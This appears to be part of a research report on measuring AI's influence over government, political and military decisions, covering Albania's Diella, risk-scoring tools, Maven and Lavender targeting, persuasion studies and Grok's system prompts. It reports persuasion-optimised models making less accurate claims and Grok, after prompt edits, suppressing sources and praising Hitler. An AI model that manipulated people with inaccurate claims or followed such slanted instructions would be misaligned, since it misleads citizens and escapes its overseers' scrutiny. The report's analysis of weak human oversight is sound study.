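AI's share of GDP is harder to measure because standard national accounts have no category for AI. They count a data centre as investment and the income from it as a return to capital, and they usually include a firm's subscription to a model in its running costs. An estimate based on AI companies' sales would measure what customers pay for AI rather than how much influence it has. Suppose the manufacturer pays £10,000 a year for the agent that places £990,000 of orders. If competition halves the price, AI's contribution to GDP falls even though the agent places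 the same orders. A boom in building data centres would also raise AI's share of GDP before the new systems had made any decisions.

Unsupervised spending comes closest to measuring decisions, but it has the worst data, and no country appears to collect it. Banks and card networks could in principle mark payments that an AI agent started, but they would not know whether a person had approved the purchase. Financial trading would dominate the total unless analysts excluded it. A program that buys and sells the same £1 million of shares a hundred times produces £200 million of transactions, while the purchasing agent, which decides which suppliers stay in business, produces less than £1 million.

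## Applying the measures to government and political decisions

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI system called Diella a minister and promised that it would rid public procurement (the state's purchasing from private firms) of corruption. The title seems to have given Diella no power. Elsewhere in Europe, officials have for years held full formal authority over some decisions while almost always following what software recommends.

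### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's website for public services. El País Uruguay's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that a state agency, AKSHI, developed and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and that the "minister" has no staff or budget of its own.

DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the president's decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and that Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. The decrees didn't name Diella as a member of the cabinet. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament still asked the Constitutional Court to strike the arrangement down. The court rejected their request in October 2026 and published its reasons in November.

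According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court described Diella as a platform that has no legal personality and can't act independently. Using such a system can't create, extend, transfer or replace the powers the law gives officials, and the official who holds a power stays responsible for its use. The court dismissed the case on narrower grounds, mainly that the decrees set no general rules it could review. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

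So Diella may legally decide nothing and therefore lack formal authority, but it could still have real authority if officials sign whatever it produces. In a speech published by the Albanian Government, Rama said that the competent commission would still make the final decision, using the information Diella provides. He also said that a very high percentage of the procurement workflow no longer involved people, which would leave the commission with little independent information.

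Other official statements make that second claim hard to believe. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama announces that the government is only now ready to start building the new procurement system. Almost a year after Diella's appointment, the head of the procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that her colleagues had barely finished its technical specifications. On this evidence, Diella's displacement in procurement was zero or very close to it.

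The government's usage figures don't change that. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* repeats the government's count of 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and 36,000 documents that carry Diella's digital seal. If the website would have issued the same documents without the seal, Diella made no decision by sealing them.

Some power over procurement passed from one group of people to another. In the same speech, Rama said that the government had taken purchasing away from ministries and main agencies and given it to a single Central Purchasing Operator. Whoever controls Diella may eventually gain power too, and those people can have relatives and friends to favour even though the software has none. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that operates Diella, of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group. El País'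 *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) reports that the agency's director and her deputy were under house arrest. There is no sign that anyone used Diella in the alleged scheme.

The plans would give Diella much more influence than it has now. Rama wants it to oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids, and to compile a file on each company from more than 40 public registers. A specification that demands a certificate only one firm holds can decide a tender before the commission meets. Shaping a tender this way would be agenda control, and no one could detect it from the commission's signature.

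Because the system isn't running yet, Albania can still record a baseline, which most governments can't. Rama says that procedures without open competition fell from 31 per cent of the total in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the latest full year, and that 23 per cent of contracts in 2025 drew a single bid, against 32.3 per cent in the European Union. Comparing Diella's later results with 2012 would therefore credit it with improvements that came before it. These figures also measure competition rather than who decides. To measure who decides, Albania would need commissions to judge a sample of tenders without Diella's files, before everyone gets used to having them.

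### Officials who rarely depart from the software

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Software calculated each person's profile from an interview, and staff could change it. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that staff did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished the scheme in 2019.

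Two Spanish tools have lasted longer. Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and officials consider the estimate when deciding on leave and parole. VioGén, which Spain's Interior Ministry launched in 2007, scores the risk that a violent partner will attack a woman again, and the police use the score to decide how much protection she gets. VioGén covered about 92,000 active cases in 2024, when officials gave the *New York Times* an acceptance rate for it.

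| Tool | What the result affects | Officials changed the result in | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Help for unemployed people | 0.58% of cases | Niklas and colleagues, 2015 |
| RisCanvi | Prison leave and parole | 3.2% of cases | AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, 2021 |
| VioGén | Police protection for women | About 5% of cases | Spanish officials, 2024 |

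None of these rates has a baseline for what people would have decided without the tool, and agreement alone doesn't show influence. The Polish software's displacement could have been anywhere from zero to 99 points, depending on which profiles the staff would have picked by themselves. The table also doesn't show how the three tools rank in influence, because the one with the most overrides might also have changed the most decisions.

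The rates also depend on when and how officials can object. Polish staff conducted the interview and typed in the answers, so an official who wanted a different profile could record a different answer and then accept the result. The log would count this as deferring to the software even though the official had steered it, so the acceptance rate would overstate the software's influence.

VioGén's rate could err the other way. The Eticas Foundation's external audit of the system, published in 2022, found that officers could raise a score but not lower it. Suppose that in 1,000 cases officers alone would have given 100 women a lower score than VioGén does and another 100 a higher one. They can't lower the first 100 scores, and they raise half of the second 100. The log shows 50 overrides, or 5 per cent, but the software has changed the result in 150 cases. Fifty women get less protection than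 the officers would have given them, and 100 get more because officers can't lower their scores.

Most criticism of VioGén concerns women who were killed after receiving a low score. The *New York Times* described a judicial review of 98 killings in which the system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. This is strong evidence that a low score does not guarantee safety. It does not show whether VioGén had power over those outcomes, because officers might have given the same women low scores without it. Finding out would require knowing how officers rated similar cases before 2007, or asking some officers to rate cases now with the score hidden.

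Portela and colleagues tested RisCanvi's influence against a baseline in *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They asked people, including professionals who use RisCanvi at work, to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison within two years, with and without help from a machine-learning version of the tool. Predictions tended to be more accurate with the tool's help, so it did influence people's judgements. But nobody's parole depended on the answers, and an official who could be blamed for releasing the wrong person may follow a high score that she would have questioned in an experiment.

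In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues (2023) randomised whether a judge saw a risk assessment before setting bail in about 1,900 real cases. They found that the assessments had little effect on the judge's decisions overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used data from the same trial in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* and found that the assessments didn't make the decisions significantly more accurate either. The trial covered one judge in one county, so we can't infer from it how Spanish police behave, but it does show that a public body can run such a trial on serious decisions.

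Accurate software can also have almost no power over an institution. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a field evaluation of a model that identified fraudulent firms for a tax department. Even after inspectors confirmed that a firm didn't exist, the department followed up late and inconsistently, because it had no clear process for acting on the model's warnings. Fraudsters benefited from the department's failure to use the model.

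In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems that governments use for surveillance and policing, in countries from the United States to China. They found that weak compliance by the people who operate the systems can nullify human oversight, in democracies as well as autocracies. Their evidence is qualitative, and they selected the systems partly because enough public information existed about them, so the comparison does not show how often oversight fails.

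### Drafting laws

Officials and legislators also use AI before there is any decision to accept or reject. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the United Arab Emirates planned to use AI to help write new laws and review existing ones, and that the government expected this to make lawmaking 70 per cent faster. Faster drafting would not necessarily transfer any power to AI, since a ministry could still make every choice itself. The government's plan to connect its laws to court judgments and data from public services matters more for power, because it would let the system regularly suggest amendments. Ministers might reject half of the suggestions and still spend most of their time on problems the system had selected.

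An ordinance in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre shows why the share of a law's text written by AI is a poor measure of how much power has passed to it. In 2023 a councillor, Ramiro Rosário, asked ChatGPT to draft a law that would stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. The Associated Press reported that he submitted the draft without changing anything or telling his 35 colleagues where it came from, and that the council passed it unanimously.

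Rosário set the aim in a 49-word prompt, and ChatGPT wrote all the text he submitted. Two of the draft's three main provisions were ideas he hadn't asked for: a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a meter, and free water for the household if the city missed it. These provisions are the best evidence of ChatGPT's influence, though an experienced legal aide might also have added a deadline. The other councillors couldn't ask where the deadline came from, because they didn't know ChatGPT had written the draft.

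ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that a presenter had told staff it could handle 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Staff would keep most of the real authority if the remaining 10 to 20 per cent consisted of deciding whom a rule covers and how strict it is, but very little if it consisted of correcting citations.

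A large share of machine-written text in Albania's legislation could be fairly harmless. Brojka (2026), in *AI in public Procurement*, notes that the government has used AI to translate its legislation and bring it into line with EU law. The EU sets much of the content, so a good translation involves few political choices. But EU directives leave some choices to national governments, and an AI draft that fills these in without marking them would settle them by default. An auditor could ask a lawyer to list a directive's open choices before seeing the AI draft, then check how many of the draft's answers legislators changed or discussed.

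### Persuading citizens

An AI system could influence politics without any official using it, by changing what citizens want. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Donating is a stronger test of persuasion than answering a questionnaire, but the ratio doesn't show how much either the AI systems or the canvassers changed what people did. If the canvassers raised an extra 10 pence per person, for example, the AI systems would have raised nearly 30.

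*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier experiment led by Hackenburg, gives a clearer idea of the size of the effect. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers compared people's views on a 100-point scale with those of a control group, so the differences are displacement in the proper sense. A model optimised for persuasion moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. In follow-ups a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

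These effects are large, but a 16-point shift in opinion doesn't translate directly into political power. The researchers paid people to take part, while real voters can close the chat window or never open it. People also care less about most of the 707 issues than about whom they will vote for. *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested conversations about candidates before the 2024 US presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and models arguing for Trump had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters.

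Even when a chatbot changes votes, it may not change who wins. Suppose a party's chatbot reaches 5,000 of 100,000 voters and persuades 4 per cent of those it reaches to switch sides. Those 200 switches move the margin by 400 votes, or 0.4 percentage points, because each one takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Few elections are that close, and if the other party's chatbot does equally well, the two effects cancel. In these experiments, the researchers also told each model which side to argue for, so whatever power it had belonged mainly to whoever wrote the instructions.

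A slant in the general-purpose assistants people already consult looks more worrying, because no rival campaign is trying to offset a slant that nobody has noticed. It might come from the training process without anyone having chosen it. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 13 per cent of eligible British voters used conversational AI for information relevant to their choice around the 2024 general election. To measure the effect of a slant, researchers would have to assign voters at random to different assistants, or to none, during a real campaign and compare how they voted. They would also have to check whether voters' views of which issues mattered had changed, because an assistant could make voters think about crime instead of housing without changing any of their opinions.

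### Software that restrains officials

The analysis so far treats any loss of influence by officials as a loss by people, but citizens might see it differently. A clerk who can refuse a permit because she dislikes the applicant, or wants a bribe, dominates him in Pettit's sense, and software that applied the same published rule to everyone would remove that power. Rama makes this argument for Diella when he calls Albania "a country of cousins", where everyone knows someone. On this view, a low override rate could benefit citizens even though the clerk loses power.

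There is good evidence that technology much simpler than AI can reduce local officials' discretion and get poor households more of what the law already promises them. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studied biometric smartcards for paying wages and pensions in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, which introduced the cards in a random order across 157 subdistricts. Payments became faster and more predictable, less money went missing before reaching recipients, and people didn't lose access to the programmes.

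The same researchers later found a much worse result in another state, Jharkhand. Requiring a fingerprint check before people could collect food rations did not reduce leakage, and people who hadn't previously linked an identity number to their rations lost about 10 per cent of their benefits. In both states software limited what local officials could do, but in Jharkhand it also created a new way to turn away people who were entitled to rations.

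Even where the software works well, the clerk's power may pass to whoever writes the rule rather than to the citizen. Bullock and colleagues warn that advanced AI could give states unprecedented means of surveillance and control, which would make a citizen safer from the local official but more exposed to the government. Removing the clerk's discretion also stops an honest clerk from quietly ignoring a cruel instruction, just as it stops a corrupt one from abusing the job.

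Guaranteed power can be used to measure who benefits when a program replaces officials. Suppose 100 households all qualify for a permit. They can't choose their official, and the strictest one grants only 40 per cent of such applications, so each household can count on a 40 per cent chance. The program that replaces the officials always approves 90 of the households and always refuses the other 10, because the registers contain errors about them. The chance each household can count on rises to 100 per cent for the 90 and falls to zero for the 10. Those 10 can regain a chance only if some official has the authority to overrule the program. That authority would bring back a little of the discretion the government wanted to abolish, and a corrupt official could sell it.

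## Applying the measures to military decisions

Armed forces that use AI to find targets usually promise that a person will make the final decision to fire. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (TRT World, *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*). That may well be true, but a commander can approve or reject only the targets that reach her, and by then software may have done most of the choosing.

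### From detection to strike

The United States runs much of its targeting through the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, describes how it works. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on a single map. Object-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live video. When a user selects a target, an algorithm can propose and rank the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the user can compare them by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Staff used to need eight or nine separate systems to do this.

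Software can influence the outcome at five steps. The errors in the table are only illustrations.

| Step | What software can settle | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Which objects in the footage get a box | It misses a farmer crossing a field |
| Nominating | Which objects become possible targets | It treats a school as part of a base |
| Ordering | Which nominations come up first | It ranks an abandoned truck above a missile launcher |
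| Choosing a weapon | Which aircraft or missile to use | It picks a bomb that also destroys the house next door |
| Firing | Whether to strike, if no person has to approve | It strikes after the target has left |

Suppose a region contains 1,000 military vehicles. The software detects 600, nominates 200 as targets and ranks them, and the commander has time to consider the top 60. She rejects 10 and approves 50. She never considered the other 940 vehicles, and a different ranking could have led her to strike 50 different ones, even though she approved every strike and her override rate of about 17 per cent looks like healthy scepticism. The software has agenda control, which a rule about the final approval doesn't limit.

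E-International Relations (2022) makes a similar argument about military decisions in general, treating them as the output of a process rather than as single moments. American planners often list in advance the events that will require a decision and the courses of action open to the commander for each. Software that helps write this list, or judges when one of the events has happened, shapes the decision before the commander makes it. The Pentagon's concept for joint command has three stages, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes AI as central to the second.

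Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote a book about Project Maven, the programme that produced the system. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, she says that the programme's developers had people at six points in their decision loop. By 2023 and 2024 computers were replacing them at three of those points, and at a fourth people only supervised. The commander still made the final decision. These counts give a rough idea of which way power is moving, but keeping two points out of six doesn't mean people kept a third of the power, because if one of the automated points is noticing, everything later depends on it.

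Central Command's vocabulary makes the earlier steps easy to overlook. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson says a spokesperson told her that AI tools generate "points of interest", a military term for everything before a decision to target. She adds that Maven can also help develop the target, pair it with a weapon and set the order of firing. Software could therefore perform most of the work at the first four steps while Central Command truthfully said that AI doesn't decide what to shoot.

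A person can approve a strike without catching an error made at an early step. On 28 February, the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, and that the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings in late November. According to TRT World's account of a preliminary investigation, officers at Central Command produced the coordinates from outdated intelligence. The school had been separate from the neighbouring military base since 2016, but military databases still listed the site as an active target.

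Nobody has established publicly what part AI played, if any. Either way, the mistake came before the last step, and a person who checked the target against the same database would have found nothing wrong. A recent photograph might have revealed the mistake, since the building was bright blue and pink and had sports fields marked on the ground.

### What "5,000 targets a day" counts

Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* reports that the number of targets produced rose from fewer than 100 a day before Maven to more than 5,000 a day during the Iran war. It attributes the figures to comments made to the magazine *Wired* by an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and drone imagery for the US government.

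The figure seems to go back to an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book. CSIS reports the official as saying that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again. GZERO Media (2026) gives Manson's figures as about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, and describes the first as the number the system "could process". A tenfold gain followed by a fivefold one would turn 100 targets a day into 5,000. The 5,000 figure therefore looks like an estimate of capacity, and the figures for actual strikes are far lower.

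| Period of the war | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| First 12 days | More than 5,500 | About 460 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

Puranoticia's *Estados Unidos confirma uso de inteligencia artificial en ofensiva aérea contra Irán* attributes the middle figure to Central Command. The other two appear in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a serving US Air Force officer. If US forces had struck 5,000 targets a day, they would have passed 13,000 on the third day.

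Even the 1,000 targets of the first day are hard to attribute to Maven. CSIS calls them a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. But *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) quotes Cooper describing the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the American assault on Iraq in 2003, fourteen years before Project Maven began. The two comparisons may measure different things. Planners also probably chose many of the first day's targets well before the war, as they had in 2003, and speed matters less for those.

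Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Critics have mostly questioned whether the number matters. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, so spare capacity would have been of little use.

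The number of targets Maven nominated is missing. If it nominated 5,000 a day while US forces struck 340, people would have turned down about 93 per cent of nominations. They might have been exercising firm control, or they might have had only enough aircraft for 340 strikes and taken the top of the list. The totals would be the same in both cases, so an analyst would need the reason for each rejection to tell them apart.

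Adoption figures also don't help measure how much power has passed to AI systems. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports a Pentagon official's count of more than 100,000 users, up from about 20,000 in May 2025. Many of the newer users may never be involved in a targeting decision.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known earlier figures come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said a system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and at its peak marked about 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The officers also said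 a sample check had found the system wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or just over seventeen 12-hour shifts. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking for a man's voice or name would remove the women, but it couldn't distinguish a fighter from a male civil defence worker or from another man with the same nickname, so it would miss most of the system's errors.

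The length of the list depended on the threshold officers set for counting someone as a militant. Like a lender setting a cut-off score, they could raise or lower the number of people Lavender marked, but they did not choose which individuals fell just above or below the threshold.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. In November 2026, the Washington Institute listed Lavender among the AI-assisted systems that Israel has used for years to generate target recommendations. That fits the magazine's account better than the army's, but the Institute mentions Lavender only in passing and adds no new evidence. The 20-second figure still depends on what the officers told the magazine.

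Both sides agree that a person looked at each target but disagree about what that person did. A record of the time spent on each target would help settle this.

### Review time per nomination

An analyst can calculate the most time that reviewers could have given each target, on average, from three numbers:

review time = reviewers × length of shift ÷ nominations

Take an invented staff of 20 reviewers who each work one 12-hour shift a day. Together they have 14,400 minutes.

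| Nominations per day | Most time available for each |
|---|---|
| 340 | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes |

These review times are upper limits, because they assume that reviewers never take breaks, talk to colleagues or wait for images to load. If two people had to check every nomination separately, the time available for each check would fall from 2.9 minutes to 1.4. To spend 15 minutes on each of 5,000 nominations, the army would need 104 reviewers instead of 20.

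The measure needs no baseline, and an army could publish it without revealing any targets. It also limits how much human control an army can claim. In 2.9 minutes a reviewer can look at a picture and a summary, but she probably could not also find out where the intelligence came from, how old it is and who has moved into the building since. In one incident Manson described to Texas Public Radio, people took around 40 seconds just to notice a farmer walking across a field that US forces were about to strike. GZERO Media reports her account of an army targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged anything.

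But the average can mislead when one approval covers many nominations. A commander who spends half an hour deciding to strike a column of 30 vehicles has spent one minute per vehicle, but may have made a careful decision about the column. Prior rules cause a similar problem. If she has spent a week deciding that her forces may strike any radar that switches on in a certain stretch of desert, she can reasonably approve each strike in seconds. But a careless rule could let through hundreds of bad nominations, so an auditor has to examine the rule as well as the time spent on each approval.

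The time needed to review a target also depends on the stakes. Ten seconds may be enough for an empty missile launcher in a remote area, while a building beside a clinic may need hours. An army could raise its average review time by spending longer than necessary on the launchers, so it would be better to report times separately for targets near civilians, and to give the shortest times as well as the average. The reviewer's experience matters too, since an analyst who has watched the same town for a year can spot in one minute what a newcomer would miss in thirty.

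A long review therefore proves little, as the Minab case suggests, because a reviewer can spend an hour with an old database and come away more confident. A very short review is stronger evidence, because it means nobody can have checked much, unless a group approval or a prior rule explains the short time. Tests with planted errors would show whether reviewers make any use of the time they have.

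### What the rules require

Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. American policy doesn't strictly require even that approval. Manson points out to Hendrix that military leaders say there will always be a human in the loop, but the policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which she thinks implies something more like supervision.

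The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise that judgement. The weapons must go through realistic testing. They must stay within the time and area the commander intended or, if they cannot, break off or ask for further instructions. People who authorise or operate them must comply with the law of war. Senior officials must review most weapons that could select and attack targets by themselves, before formal development and again before fielding.

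None of this specifies how much judgement is appropriate. A 2021 Congressional Research Service report on the earlier version, cited by E-International Relations, found that the phrase was meant to be flexible, so that the amount could vary with the weapon and the situation. There are sensible reasons for that, since a ship's defences against incoming missiles may have to fire faster than anyone can think, while an attack on a building can usually wait. But an army could call 42 minutes, 2.9 minutes or 20 seconds appropriate, and the wording alone wouldn't show that it was wrong.

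The directive is also about weapons, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Maven recommends targets to people who then order the strikes, so it doesn't obviously fall under that definition, even if those people accept every recommendation. Maven probably has the most influence at the steps the directive covers in the least detail.

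International talks have a similar gap. A United Nations group of government experts on autonomous weapons meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons. The group was asked to work out elements of a possible agreement by consensus and report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. Its 2025 draft called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context. The draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks. Software that finds, ranks and pairs every target and then waits for somebody to click "accept" would probably not meet that description.

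### Whether faster analysis gives commanders more control

Speed may threaten control, but a commander who never sees most of the available intelligence has little control either. Breaking Defense (2024) quotes a description of how the US military used to handle drone footage: teams of seven people, working seven days a week, could process about 15 per cent of it, and the rest was discarded. Compared with that baseline, software that processes all the footage takes few decisions away from people, because nobody was looking at the other 85 per cent.

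Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In a 12-hour shift, that is about 22 minutes of analysis. If software did all the collecting, the same analyst could spend the whole shift on analysis.

However, armies can use the time saved to employ fewer people. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people with Maven matched one from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000. If all 2,000 had spent 3 per cent of a 12-hour day on analysis, they would have done 720 hours of it. Twenty people who did nothing else all day could do 240. The comparison is very rough, since Cukor wasn't describing that cell and many of the 2,000 surely weren't analysts. Still, it shows how each analyst could have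 far more time to think while the total time people spent thinking fell by two-thirds.

Most of the published evidence is about volume. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports the NGA director as saying that analysts had sorted through 40 per cent more imagery in a year with help from computer vision. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement, but its evidence is about speed and staffing. An exercise that matched an earlier cell's performance doesn't show how many civilians either would have hit.

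The Washington Institute gives a better example of increased control. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who learns of a missile battery in time can turn away, attack it or carry on. The faster warning therefore increases the pilot's "power to", though the figures are the general's own.

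The farmer in the field is another example. The software detected him 40 seconds before the people did, but they still noticed him in time to call off the strike, so the software did not change the outcome. With less time before the strike, they could have noticed him too late and killed him.

The same ability can lead to a strike nobody would otherwise have made. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. A person gave the order, as the rules required, but he couldn't have ordered a strike on a vehicle he didn't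 know about. The software's influence on that decision was about as large as Dahl's measure allows.

Shabibi also examined the years after Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017 and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. In his headline, he says that harm increased. That doesn't establish that Maven was responsible, because the US government had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and the military still keeps secret which strikes in Iraq and Syria used the software.

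Armies are better placed than most institutions to get a baseline, because they already hold exercises. An army could give two targeting cells the same footage of a mock battlefield and hide the software's nominations and ranking from one of them. This would measure the software's displacement and show which cell struck more of the mock schools and clinics. Exercises leave out the fear and exhaustion of war, so the army would also have to check the results against investigations of real strikes. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, whoever made the decision.

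## Dividing the power among developers, states and users

Suppose the benefits office's AI system starts advising officers to refuse 35 per cent of self-employed claimants instead of 25 per cent. That same month, the developer released a new model and the office added an instruction telling the system to be strict about missing paperwork. Displacement and the compliance weight would show how far the new advice changed the officers' decisions, but not whether the developer or the office caused the change in advice.

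The office can find out by running the same claims again with each change on its own. The figures here are invented.

| Model | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 25% | 26% |
| New model | 27% | 35% |

Restoring the old model would lower the rate by 9 points, and restoring the old instructions would lower it by 8, so either party could have prevented most of the 10-point rise. The effects overlap because the new model takes the strict line much more literally than the old one did.

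An auditor who needs shares that add up to 10 can use the Shapley value, which averages the effect of each change over every order in which the changes could have happened. The new model adds 2 points if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, so the developer gets 5.5 points. The office gets the average of 1 and 8, or 4.5. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to split a bill, but the 9 and the 8 are more useful for measuring power because they are the amounts each party could have changed alone.

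These numbers don't measure what anyone intended. The developer may never have heard of the office, and the office may have expected its new line to affect only a few careless applicants. An auditor also needs evidence that somebody could have predicted the result before saying that they steered it.

### Seven points of control

People can change what an AI system does at several points, from the factory that makes its chips to the person who reads its advice.

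| Point of control | Who can change the outcome | How quickly | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Chip makers, data-centre owners, governments that control exports | Years to build, days to withhold | Other governments, rival suppliers |
| Training | The developer | Weeks or months | Customers who test a model before accepting it, regulators |
| Written rules for the model's behaviour | The developer | A day to rewrite, longer to train in | The developer's staff, and critics if the rules are public |
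| Hidden instructions | The developer or deployer | Minutes | Hardly anyone outside, unless the instructions are public |
| Access | The developer or cloud provider | Minutes, or a notice period | Courts, rival suppliers |
| Law | Legislators, regulators, heads of government | Hours for an order, years for a statute | Courts, voters |
| Day-to-day use | The deployer and its staff | Immediately | Managers, and developers through their contracts |

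Points of control also differ in how precisely they let someone direct a model's behaviour. The owner of a data centre can stop a model from running, which affects everyone who uses it, but usually can't make it favour one household over another. Someone who can edit the model's hidden instructions may be able to make it do so.

A system with many points of control can still have few checks. Sania and colleagues followed six government systems through ten stages, from the original idea to current use, and traced the harmful outcomes to choices by developers, administrators and users. When many organisations shared a system, each could pass responsibility to the others, and formal oversight often didn't apply to systems run by a single executive authority, especially in security or the military.

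### What developers can change

Most chatbots receive a system prompt, a block of text that comes before the user's question and that the user normally doesn't see. Elon Musk's company xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok several times in 2025. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, which xAI attributed to an unauthorised edit. The company then started publishing its prompts.

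In July, xAI gave Grok a new prompt with an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and said the faulty update had been active for 16 hours.

Because the prompts were by then public, outsiders could test their effect. *The New York Times* put a set of political questions to Grok under different versions of the prompt, and reported that the July versions had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them. Like the benefits office's table, this test held the model constant and varied the instructions. It is much stronger evidence that the people who wrote the prompts caused the shift than a comparison of Grok's answers in May and July would be, since the model might also have changed between those months. Publishing the prompts made xAI's changes easier to notice afterwards, but didn't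 prevent them.

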